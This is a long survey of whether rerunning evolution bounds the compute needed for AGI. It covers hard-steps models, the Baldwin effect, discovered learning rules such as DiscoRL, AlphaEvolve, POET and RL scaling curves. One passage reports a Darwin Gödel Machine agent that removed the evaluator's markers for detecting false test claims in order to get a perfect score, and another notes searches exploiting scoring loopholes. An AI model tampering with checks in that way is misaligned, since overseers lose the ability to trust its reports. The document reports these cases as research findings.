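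Yudkowsky's essay already contained an answer, which is that the cost of a method puts an upper limit on the cost of human-level intelligence only if the method works. He doubted that greatly enlarging the networks of the time would work. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that developers have so far kept making progress by scaling up networks, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. It also finds that they improved their algorithms much faster than Cotra had assumed, so her dates now look too late. Both findings are about neural networks, and nobody has tried anything close to a full rerun of evolution.

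Karnofsky is right that an upper bound doesn't have to describe the path engineers take, and the fact that they will probably do better is a poor reason to reject one. But Yudkowsky is right that the evolutionary estimate is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because nearly all the interesting possibilities require far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP. The estimate is also an upper bound only if a rerun of evolution would succeed.

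### Why observers can't trust their own case

As section one explained, observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rarely it evolves elsewhere. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

A simulated planet isn't selected in this way, because the developer will be there to observe it even if intelligence never evolves. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think the simple evolutionary argument doesn't work as it stands.

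The strength of the argument from evolution depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. On one view, a person should treat her existence as evidence that many observers exist. She is then 100 million times as likely to find herself in a universe where one planet in ten evolves intelligence as in an equally large one where one planet in a billion does, so she should strongly favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. On another view, she should reason as if she were a random member of whatever observers exist. Her existence then favours neither hypothesis. Neither view is generally accepted, so a cautious forecaster should look for evidence that counts under both.

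Convergent evolution provides some evidence that problem-solving animals are not extremely unlikely to evolve, because human observers could have existed without clever octopuses or crows. Octopuses can open jars and find their way through mazes, and some crows make tools. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. If it took a one-in-a-million accident to get from such a worm to an animal that can solve problems, it would be a remarkable coincidence for that to have happened on two separate branches.

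In slides on the problem, Carl Shulman considers three explanations for why octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent. Human-level intelligence may be easy to reach once animals have nervous systems. The hard step may be getting from these animals' level to the human level. Or their common ancestor may have happened to have a rare kind of brain that its descendants could easily enlarge. In that case, octopuses and people benefited from the same luck, so the octopus isn't an independent test of how easily intelligence evolves.

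The evidence is therefore quite good for the step from early brains to clever animals, but weak for the steps before and after it. A developer who started with a random network of a few dozen neurons might never produce the lucky ancestor, and one who reached the level of a chimpanzee might get no further. Humans are the only surviving species with language and cumulative culture on this scale, and they had to exist for anyone to ask the question.

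### Hard steps and their spacing

The timing of evolution is another source of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligent life depends on a series of very unlikely steps. In his model, a step is "hard" if it would usually take much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. Suppose there are n hard steps, which must happen in order, with average waiting times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. If the planet is habitable for a time T, the chance that they all happen is about

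P = Tⁿ / (n! × t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)

where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. On the rare planets that succeed, the average gap between steps is

T / (n + 1)

The average time left after the last step is the same. Surprisingly, the gaps don't depend on how hard each step is.

Suppose a planet is habitable for six billion years and intelligence requires two steps in order. The first takes a trillion years on average, and the second takes 100 trillion. Only about one planet in 5.6 million completes both. On those planets, the first step happens at two billion years on average, and the second at four billion. Each step is so unlikely that its chance is almost the same in any year, so success is equally likely at any pair of dates in the right order. Two dates chosen at random divide the six billion years, on average, into three equal parts.

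Earth has been habitable for about four billion years and may remain so for roughly another billion, until the brightening Sun makes it too hot. If that remaining billion years is a typical gap between hard steps, the model suggests about four of them. The economist Robin Hanson prefers about six, with anything from three to twelve plausible.

The difficulty of a simulation depends on how many of these steps came after the first nervous systems, because a developer who begins with simulated neurons doesn't have to repeat the earlier ones. Commonly suggested hard steps, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells, came long before nervous systems. If human intelligence was itself the last hard step, the others should be scattered evenly over the preceding four billion years. With four steps in total, there is about a 61% chance that none of the other three fell within the last 600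 million years. With six steps, the chance is about 44%. On this model, a developer would most likely face one or two hard steps.

Ahuja and Schmidt describe a more optimistic argument by Erdil, who thinks all the abilities that set general intelligence apart developed within the past ten million years. Hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart, so he infers that the last one happened before then and that every step since has been easy. This is good evidence against several hard steps in that period, because the model almost never puts them so close together, but it doesn't rule out a single one. If only easy steps follow a hard one, observers will appear soon after it, so it will always seem recent to them.

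### Were the steps hard at all?

In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues challenged the model itself in *Science Advances*, arguing that complex life may have taken so long because conditions on Earth weren't suitable earlier. Large, active animals need a lot of oxygen, for example, and for most of the planet's history the air contained very little. Temperature, salt and nutrients in the oceans also had to change. On this account, each stage happened fairly quickly once conditions allowed it.

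The main evidence that some evolutionary steps were hard is that they seem to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues argue that an easy step can also look unique. Other lineages may have taken it and died out without leaving fossils, or the first lineage to succeed may have occupied the available territory and food, which kept others from taking the same step.

Human intelligence may be a case of this. Several kinds of human with large brains and stone tools lived at the same time as *Homo sapiens* and then disappeared. If they had been the only humans, they might have built something similar. But they were close relatives of *Homo sapiens*, so they are weak evidence that an unrelated animal could have done it.

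Mills and colleagues offer another explanation for the dates, but they don't prove that the steps were easy. If they are right, a developer could save much simulated time by making conditions suitable from the start. Most of the delays they describe came before the first nervous systems, though, so a simulation that begins with neurons would save less.

### How many reruns might it take?

Suppose each remaining hard step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening within 600 million years, the time since the first nervous systems evolved. The table compares a developer who keeps restarting from simple neurons with one who runs a single simulation until all the steps have happened.

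| Hard steps remaining | Average number of separate reruns | Average length of one continuous run | Computation for the continuous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 | about 1 × Earth's | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 × | 10⁴⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | 2 million | 2,000 × | 2 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 6 billion | 3,000 × | 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP |

If evolving intelligence takes several hard steps, restarting is extremely wasteful, because a run that completes one step will usually end before completing the next and lose its progress. A continuous run keeps that progress. Evolution on Earth has limited time because the sun is getting hotter, but a simulation doesn't have to include that warming.

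Running evolution for longer greatly reduces the effect of bad luck. In Hanson's middle scenario, only about one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilisation that expands through space. If success depends on six hard steps, making the habitable period N times longer multiplies the chances by about N⁶, so a period about 2,000 times as long would make success likely. With three steps, it would have to be about five million times as long. Erdil combined Hanson's model with AI researcher John Schulman's similar point that one long computation is far more useful than many short ones. He concluded that the selection effect would probably multiply the computation required by no more than a million, which would raise Cotra's estimate to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Hanson's figure covers the planet's whole history, so the correction should be smaller for a simulation that begins with neurons.

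The true chance of each step is unknown, so one in a thousand is only an illustration. If a single remaining step had a chance of one in a trillion, a continuous run would have to last a trillion times as long as Earth's, and saving progress from earlier steps wouldn't help. The evidence from octopuses and crows makes such a step unlikely midway through the evolution of human intelligence, but it doesn't rule one out at the end, between clever animals and people.

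A developer could improve on waiting by saving the simulation at promising moments and running many copies from there, each with slightly different animals. But someone would have to recognise those moments, and an observer of the first vertebrates would have had little reason to choose them over the ancestors of squid.

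## Evolution combined with learning

Simulated evolution may need less luck if its animals can learn. An animal whose genes are nearly right can learn the rest through practice and leave more offspring than its rivals, so selection can favour a partial design before the whole one has evolved.

This is why researchers put a learning loop inside an evolutionary one. The evolutionary loop can vary a body, a network's wiring or its learning rule, and it keeps the candidates that perform best after the learning loop has trained them.

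Evolving agents that learn takes a lot of computation, because the total is roughly the number of candidates multiplied by the computation in one lifetime. It is worthwhile only if learning greatly shortens the evolutionary search or leads it to designs it wouldn't otherwise find.

### The Baldwin effect

In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a way for learning to guide evolution even though parents don't pass on what they have learned. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presented the first computer model of this "Baldwin effect". In the model, an animal's brain has 20 possible connections, and the animal benefits only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. An animal with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so natural selection can't favor partial progress towards the correct combination.

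The model has 1,000 individuals with 20 genes each. A gene marked 1 sets its connection correctly, and one marked 0 sets it wrongly for life. A question mark leaves the setting to learning. Each individual gets up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided settings and stops if it finds the right combination. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the formula for its fitness:

F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

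Here i is the number of guesses the individual used. An individual born with every connection right has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds the answer has a fitness of 1. Fitter individuals are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit the original genes, including the question marks, but nothing the parents learned.

The formula gives these average results for individuals with no wrong genes:

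| Settings left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would show a fitness of 1. With learning, fitness rises as genotypes get closer to the peak, so selection can move the population toward it gradually.

At the start, half of the genes are question marks, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. Only about three individuals in 1,000 have no wrong genes. Even so, at least one individual finds the answer in a little over 40% of starting populations. Without learning, this would happen in about one population in a thousand. A successful learner has many more offspring than the rest, and the wrong genes soon disappear. Turney reports that after 50 generations about 55% of the genes were right and 45% were still question marks.

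The second part of the Baldwin effect is that learned skills gradually become innate. Guessing takes time, so individuals born with more of the right settings do better. But this pressure weakens when few question marks remain, as going from five to none raises fitness by only 3%. In a longer run by Inman Harvey, which Turney describes, question marks kept getting rarer over 500 generations but never disappeared.

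Too much learning can slow evolution down. If every individual had a billion guesses, nearly all those without wrong genes would find the answer in a tiny fraction of the time available, so selection would barely favour any of them over the others. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (Keesing and Stork, 1990) also found that the genes of networks that learned to recognise patterns evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning.

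Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020) point out in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* that the environment also affects whether evolution favours learning. Selection may favour innate behaviour if conditions never change, but the ability to learn is more useful when conditions change noticeably between generations and slowly within a lifetime. Evolving agents in one unchanging world might therefore produce excellent instincts instead of general intelligence.

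### Could evolution have managed without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. Real genes don't each control one connection, and real problems usually reward partial success. The individuals also have to recognise the right combination when they find it, so evolution must already have given them some way of detecting success.

In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) raise the more damaging objection that evolution can sometimes solve Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. Hinton and Nowlan never saw this happen, and thought that even if a perfect individual appeared, mating would break up its combination of genes before it could spread. Santos and colleagues calculated that such an individual would have more than one perfect offspring on average, so the combination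 would usually spread once it appeared. When they simulated 1,000 individuals that couldn't learn, the perfect combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

Larger populations did much better. With 100,000 individuals and no learning, the perfect combination took 28 generations on average to take over, about as fast as in the original model with learning. This also required fewer tests, because 100,000 individuals test one combination each per generation, while a thousand learners with 1,000 guesses each can test up to a million.

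Learning could still be more efficient in nature, where a guess takes far less time and energy than producing another animal. In this computer model, it saves no work because a guess and a new individual require about the same amount. The result also depends on a choice of numbers that favors learning. With 30 genes and the same 1,000 guesses, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

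Santos and colleagues accept that the Baldwin effect can happen, but not that this problem requires it. They also found no convincing case of it in nature. For a developer, the case for combining the loops therefore depends on having a learning method better than random guessing. Hinton and Nowlan had already suggested that such methods would strengthen their argument. Reinforcement learning is one, if the agent gets some reward to learn from.

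### Bodies that make learning easier

By 2021 researchers could run both evolution and learning with neural networks in simulated physical worlds. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved animal-like bodies made of a head, limbs and joints. There were about 10¹⁸ possible bodies with fewer than ten limbs.

Each run started with 576 different bodies. A new neural network learned to control each body through 5 million steps of reinforcement learning. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies, chose the one with the highest reward after training, and made a copy with a random change, such as an extra limb or a stiffer joint. The copy inherited the body but not the trained network, so it had to learn from scratch. A run tested about 4,000 bodies over a total of 20 billion steps and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors.

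Some populations evolved on flat ground, others on rough ground, and the most demanding world also required them to push a box to a target. The researchers took the ten best bodies from each world and trained new networks to control them in eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world made new skills easier to learn. They did better than bodies from flat ground in seven of the eight tasks, and the differences grew when the researchers cut the training to a fifth of the original amount.

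Later generations also needed less practice to perform as well as their ancestors, which Gupta and colleagues describe as the first demonstration of a Baldwin effect in evolving bodies. They attribute the faster learning partly to bodies that were more stable and wasted less energy. Since selection depended on reward after a fixed amount of practice, it probably favoured fast learners indirectly.

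*Lamarck's Revenge* (2023) found a similar trend in simulated robots. The robots' gains from learning grew over the generations, and grew more than in a comparison where only their brains evolved. The robots could also inherit learned traits, an idea associated with the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Animals can't do this through their genes, but a program can copy a parent's trained weights to its offspring when their networks have the same structure.

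Gupta's experiment shows that an outer loop can find a better starting point for learning. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because a body that balances easily doesn't help with proving theorems. People also designed the learning rule and the type of network, and neither changed during the experiment.

### Searching for the rule itself

Other researchers have used the outer loop to search for the learning rule. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) limited the search to a family of rules that theorists had already proved would improve an agent. It used a neural network to represent the part of the rule that could vary, and improved the network with evolution strategies, a method that tries many small random changes to the weights and moves them towards the changes that worked best. Human mathematicians had to supply the limit on the search, which excluded many useless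 rules.

The strongest result so far came from DeepMind. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a learning rule that is itself a neural network. Ordinary reinforcement learning rules specify what an agent predicts, such as its future reward. DiscoRL agents also make predictions that initially have no meaning, and the search can find a use for them. The rule starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it.

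A large population of agents then uses the shared rule in many different games. After the agents have learned for a while, the program estimates how a small change to the rule would have affected their performance. If η stands for the rule's weights, θ for an agent's weights after an update, and J for the reward it then gets, the calculation is in outline

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ × dθ/dη

The first factor is how the reward depends on the agent, and the second is how the agent depends on the rule that trained it. Their product, called a meta-gradient, gives a direction in which to change every weight in the rule. Natural selection has no such gradient, because mutations are random and selection acts only on the resulting animals. DiscoRL has an outer and an inner loop, but its outer loop uses much more information than evolution does.

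Oh and colleagues discovered one version, Disco57, using 57 Atari video games. In their *Nature* paper, it scored 13.86 on these games, where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, and beat all the existing rules they compared it with, including MuZero's. Unchanged, the rule also trained agents successfully in two sets of games that the search hadn't used. The researchers then added those games to the search and produced Disco103, which they tested in three more unfamiliar settings, including the dungeon game NetHack. Across all these tests, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods. The rules improved as the researchers added more varied and complex games.

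*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores for 60 hours. Even at the chips' top speed, this would be only about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4's training and a negligible fraction of the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimated for evolution. But the search started with networks, games and rewards that people had designed, and it followed a gradient. It shows that finding a good learning rule can take little computation under those conditions, but provides almost no evidence about how much computation would be needed when starting with a few neurons.

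Later tests suggest that the rule isn't best in every setting. Gaspard trained small networks for 4 million steps on six standard tasks, using either Disco103 or DQN, which DeepMind researchers designed by hand in the 2010s. DQN did better on four of the six. However, the conditions differed from those in DeepMind's search, because the networks were much smaller and, in the Atari games, read the console's memory instead of the screen.

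*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compared DiscoRL with two other methods across two games and five reward sizes. The ranking of the three methods changed with both the game and the reward size, although the methods also used different networks. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) studies how the DiscoRL rule works when an agent's teammate is also learning. The search that produced the rule didn't cover this case, because its agents learned in separate games.

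DiscoRL's learning rule can train agents in many games, but each agent learns only one game and needs a great deal of practice. That is still some way from a machine that keeps learning throughout its life. Ineffable Intelligence could clearly use a method of discovering better learning rules, though, and the former colleagues Silver hired for it include Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL.

### Letting a language model propose the changes

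The outer loop can also search through programs. Random changes are particularly wasteful there, since changing a few characters in a working program usually stops it from running. A language model trained on a huge amount of code can propose changes that make sense.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works this way. The user provides a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and gives them to Google's Gemini models, which suggest edits. It runs the edited programs, scores them and saves the promising ones. The database keeps a variety of good programs as well as the best one, because a lower-scoring program may contain an idea that becomes useful later.

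AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64, and the mathematician Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that searched for such methods by following a gradient, so its evolutionary search had an inner loop too. Anyone can check the result exactly by expanding the algebra.

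DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Google reported that another evolved program, which assigns jobs to its computers, recovered 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. This is valuable, but outsiders can't check the figure the way they can check the multiplication method.

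Later in 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and found better ones in several. They had to write the evaluators carefully, because the search could exploit loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem.

In May 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, which applies the loop to the program that proposes the changes. The system starts with a coding agent that can read and edit files and run tests. The agent examines its failures on programming problems and rewrites part of its own software. The system tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it still works. Later agents can descend from any member of the archive, including weak ones.

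After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Automatic tests checked the solutions. The agent improved less when the researchers removed the archive or had an unchanging agent make all the modifications. The new software also improved the performance of other language models, so the gains didn't depend entirely on the original model.

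The researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, but one agent cheated by removing the markers that the evaluator used to detect false claims, and got a perfect score. Animals can't tamper with natural selection in this way because it has no written score, whereas a developer always has to write one.

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could change their tools but not their language model's weights, so the model's ability limited how far the agents could improve. Weng and colleagues' group-evolving agents had the same limit.

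In January 2026 Mert Yuksekgonul, Yu Sun and colleagues removed this limit with TTT-Discover, a system that trains the language model by reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. Using an open model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, it improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets. It also wrote programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones. Experts or competition organisers reviewed the solutions. The model learned only to solve the problem it was given, which is far from continual learning, but the system does combine an inner loop of reinforcement learning with a search that starts from human knowledge.

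The same kind of search can look for learning algorithms. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms With Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and Hennes, 2026) proposes using AlphaEvolve to find new ones for games with hidden information, where designers have often relied on intuition. The resulting algorithms are ordinary code, which is easier to read and analyse than a rule stored in a neural network. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a severe lack of comparisons between these approaches, so it is hard to say which finds better rules.

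All these language-model systems start with extensive knowledge learned from human text. Gemini had been trained on text about matrix multiplication and optimisation before AlphaEvolve made its first edit, and the starting program was already a sensible one. The success of these systems is therefore evidence for adding selection to models trained on human text. It doesn't show what blind evolution could do, or make rerunning evolution any more practical.

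### Where evolutionary search slows down

In 1988 Richard Lenski began an evolution experiment that has run for decades, starting 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from almost identical cells. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of sugar, where the bacteria go through nearly seven generations before the next transfer. The researchers regularly freeze samples so that they can make later bacteria compete with their ancestors. They measure fitness as how fast a population grows relative to the ancestor, which has a fitness of 1.

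In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two descriptions of the first 50,000 generations. One curve levelled off at a maximum. The other was

fitness = (bt + 1)^a

where t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. This curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It fitted the measurements better, and when the researchers fitted it to the first 20,000 generations only, it predicted the later ones well. The curve with a maximum predicted too little improvement.

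Values of about 0.095 for a and 0.005 for b roughly reproduce the measured results. They give a fitness of 1.36 after 5,000 generations and 1.69 after 50,000. Each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24, so if the trend continued, fitness would reach about 2.1 after 500,000 generations, which would take the laboratory roughly 200 years.

Evolution can thus keep improving an organism without reaching a fixed ceiling, but the improvement soon becomes too slow to be useful when time is short. The curve can't continue forever, because there must be some limit to how fast a cell can divide. It also measures only how well the bacteria grow in one kind of flask, where a more complicated organism would have little advantage.

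One of the 12 populations did evolve a new ability: after about 31,000 generations, some of its bacteria began to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks all along but that *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted evolution from the frozen samples to test whether this was pure luck. The ability evolved again only in descendants of cells from generation 20,000 or later, so earlier mutations must have made it more likely. Nobody could have predicted the ability from the slow rise in fitness, so a developer choosing points from which to restart a simulation might well have skipped generation 20,000.

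Artificial-life systems, in which small computer programs copy themselves and compete, have often stalled in a different way. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Parasites about half as long soon evolved, which used their neighbours' code to copy themselves, and then hosts evolved resistance. After that, major novelties stopped appearing. In the late 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues measured how new adaptations accumulated in several artificial-life systems and in the fossil record, and found continuing growth only in the fossil record.

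One explanation is that these worlds were too small. A flask in Lenski's experiment holds hundreds of millions of bacteria at the end of each day, each with over four million letters of DNA, while Tierra held only a few thousand very short programs. Another is that a fixed world runs out of problems. Once every program copies itself efficiently and resists the common parasites, there may be little left to gain. The bacteria kept improving in a constant flask, which is some evidence against this second explanation, but they mostly became better at the same task, and most populations never evolved a new way of life.

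A search can also stall because no path leads to the next improvement, as in Hinton and Nowlan's problem. In 2003 Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tested this in Avida, a descendant of Tierra, by rewarding programs for a complicated logical operation. The operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they didn't. Rewarding the simpler operations let selection favor partial progress, much as learning did in the 1987 model. But the researchers knew in advance which steps might lead to the goal, and nobody has such a list for getting from simple neurons to general intelligence.

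### Worlds that evolve too

One proposed remedy is to let the environment change along with its inhabitants, so that new problems appear as they solve the old ones. This is the third pillar of Clune's AI-generating algorithms. One of the best-known examples is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Clune, Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019. In POET, two-legged walkers learn to cross obstacle courses.

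POET starts with a walker on a nearly flat course. It periodically makes new courses by randomly changing old ones, for example by widening a gap or adding stumps. It keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and favors unfamiliar ones. Each course has its own walker, but the program regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better there.

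These transfers were important. One walker on flat ground had learned to move on one knee, which worked well enough there. POET sent a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up to get over them. When POET moved the copy back to flat ground, it was faster than the original. Training only on flat ground would probably never have produced this improvement, because the walker became slower when it began learning to stand. Walkers trained from scratch on the hardest courses that POET solved could not complete them, and walkers trained on a series of steadily harder versions usually failed too.

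The original program could vary only a few kinds of obstacle, so it eventually ran short of new ones. In 2020 Wang, Clune and colleagues released a version that could generate a much wider range of landscapes. They counted how many new courses each version created and solved. The original's count levelled off, while the new version was still adding courses when the run ended. This is good evidence that a wider range of possible landscapes can delay a plateau. But every landscape was a strip of ground for an agent to walk across, so even an endless run would only have improved the agents' walking.

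*GREMLIN* tries to combine this third pillar with the search for learning rules. Gaspard replaced the human-designed games in DeepMind's method with games made by random neural networks. In each game, an agent sees 32 numbers and a clock and chooses among four actions. One random network determines how the numbers change. Half of the reward depends on matching the choices of a second random network, and half on a third network's score for the resulting numbers. This makes the supply of games practically unlimited, because nobody has to design each one by hand.

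Gaspard's learning rule started with random weights and trained on 16 of these games for about 225 million steps. It then trained new agents better than the original random rule did on all 26 test games, including six designed by people. On one of those six, LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, the average score rose from −185 to 47. The hand-designed DQN averaged 188 and also beat the new rule on the other five human-designed games. Results varied widely. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents trained by the new rule did almost as well as DQN, while the other two did worse than agents trained by the random rule.

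The search used less than a hundredth of the experience that went into Disco57, so its low scores don't show that random games can't work. Human design still influenced the choice of games, because Gaspard kept only those in which a variant of DQN, a human-designed learner, could learn to beat simple patterns of action. The 16 games also stayed the same throughout the run, so they didn't evolve along with the agents playing them.

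Gaspard suggests comparing training on a fixed set of games with the same amount of training on a continual supply of new ones. If the new games led to a much better learning rule, that would support Clune's proposal. If both rules levelled off below DQN, the more likely explanation would be that random worlds lack something that people put into the worlds they design, such as goals that take many steps to reach, and adding more random worlds would not fix that.

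## Diminishing returns in reinforcement learning

Gaspard's proposed test depends on whether learning reaches a plateau, and people use that word for three different situations.

A score can stop rising because the test has a maximum. A pupil who answers 98 out of 100 questions correctly can gain only two more marks, however much more she learns. A training run can also level off well below the maximum, because one model, trained on one set of problems with one algorithm, has gained nearly all it can from them. Or a whole method can stop improving, in which case no affordable larger model, better algorithm or richer set of problems would help much.

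A graph of scores against computation can flatten because the model has reached the top of the test, because the training run has levelled off, or because reinforcement learning as a whole has stopped improving. These look much the same on the graph, but only the last would stop reinforcement learning from leading to general intelligence. In the first case researchers can write a harder test, and in the second a developer can start another run with a bigger model.

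### How a single run levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning levels off in language models. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one graphics chip, in this case Nvidia's GB200. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems. They kept back another 1,000 problems, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each of these 16 times. Its average accuracy followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

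R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R is the model's accuracy after reinforcement learning with an amount of computation C, and R₀ is its starting accuracy. A is the asymptote, the level that accuracy approaches but doesn't exceed, so A − R₀ is the most the model can gain. Cmid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of that gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose a model starts at 30%, its asymptote is 60% and B is 1. At Cmid it has made half of the possible gain and scores 45%. At ten times Cmid it has made 1/(1 + 1/10) of the gain, or 91%, and scores about 57%. At a hundred times Cmid it has made 99% of the gain and scores 59.7%. The first tenfold increase after the midpoint adds about 12 percentage points, and the next adds less than 2.5. If B were 2, roughly its value in the researchers' best recipe, the asymptote would still be 60%, but the model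 would make 99% of the gain by ten times Cmid.

To test the curve, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, or more than 11 years on a single chip. The later scores closely followed the forecast. They repeated the test with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, and a forecast based on the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

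Such forecasts help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run. They are a weaker test of the asymptote, because doubling the computation changes the score little near the top of the curve. In the example, going from ten to twenty times Cmid raises the score only from 57.3% to 58.6%, and a curve with a slightly higher asymptote would predict almost the same scores. When the researchers repeated one recipe three times, the margin of error in the asymptote was about two percentage points.

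### A ceiling that moves

The asymptote depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. In their system, some chips generate the model's answers while others update its weights. The two groups run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. This matters because the training algorithm relies on the ratio of those probabilities. Calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers reduces the mismatch. In an early version of the recipe, that change alone raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61.

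Rounding error was part of what kept this model from getting past 52% in the first version. Someone who had seen only that version might have concluded that reinforcement learning could not improve the model further.

Other changes also raised the asymptote. Two newer formulas for updating the weights did much better than a popular older one. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 and training it on more problems at a time both slowed its early progress but gave it a higher asymptote. A developer who tested these two changes with little computation would therefore have wrongly rejected them. Scout had a much higher asymptote than the smaller model, and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

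These gains are not additive. When Khatri and colleagues removed the precision fix from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-weight model still reached about the same asymptote, although Scout did worse. Undoing most of the other choices one at a time also affected the speed of learning more than the asymptote. The jump from 0.52 to 0.61 came from repairing a weakness in one recipe, and a developer shouldn't expect another nine points from each further repair.

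The experiments are good evidence that the method can do better than the level at which a single run plateaus. They are less informative about general intelligence, because the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems and nearly all the work was in mathematics. The curve also measures accuracy on a single attempt, so it doesn't settle whether training widens the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

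### Straight lines and bends

Several studies from 2026 use a simpler formula, the log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same amount to the score. Shen and colleagues used it for their chess models because most of their runs ended long before scores levelled off, too early to estimate a ceiling. Only their 20-million-weight model provided enough data to do so. For that model, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling, so pretraining seems to affect how high practice can raise the score as well as how fast.

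The two laws agree over short ranges because the middle of a sigmoid is nearly straight when computation is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The table compares the sigmoid from the earlier example with its tangent at Cmid, a straight line that rises about 17 points for each tenfold increase in computation.

| Computation, relative to Cmid | Sigmoid | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 39.8% |
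| 1 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 57.3% | 62.3% |
| 100 | 59.7% | 79.5% |
| 10,000 | 60.0% | 114% |

Between half of Cmid and twice Cmid, the predictions of the sigmoid and the straight line differ by no more than 0.2 points, which is less than the noise in most tests. At a hundred times Cmid they differ by 20 points, and eventually the straight line predicts an impossible score. Neither formula is evidence about what happens far beyond the data, because the choice of formula determines whether there is a ceiling, whatever data it is fitted to.

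Returns diminish under both laws. On this straight line, each extra percentage point requires increasing total computation by about 14%, with no fixed limit below a score of 100%. Lenski's bacteria also improved more and more slowly, without an obvious ceiling.

Cheng and colleagues tested how far such forecasts hold. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of training for two Qwen models, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the total computation. Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on mathematics and programming began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

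The forecasts were reliable up to that doubling of computation for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but less reliable for programming and planning. Forecasting was harder here than in the study by Khatri and colleagues, because the tests included subjects that the models hadn't practised.

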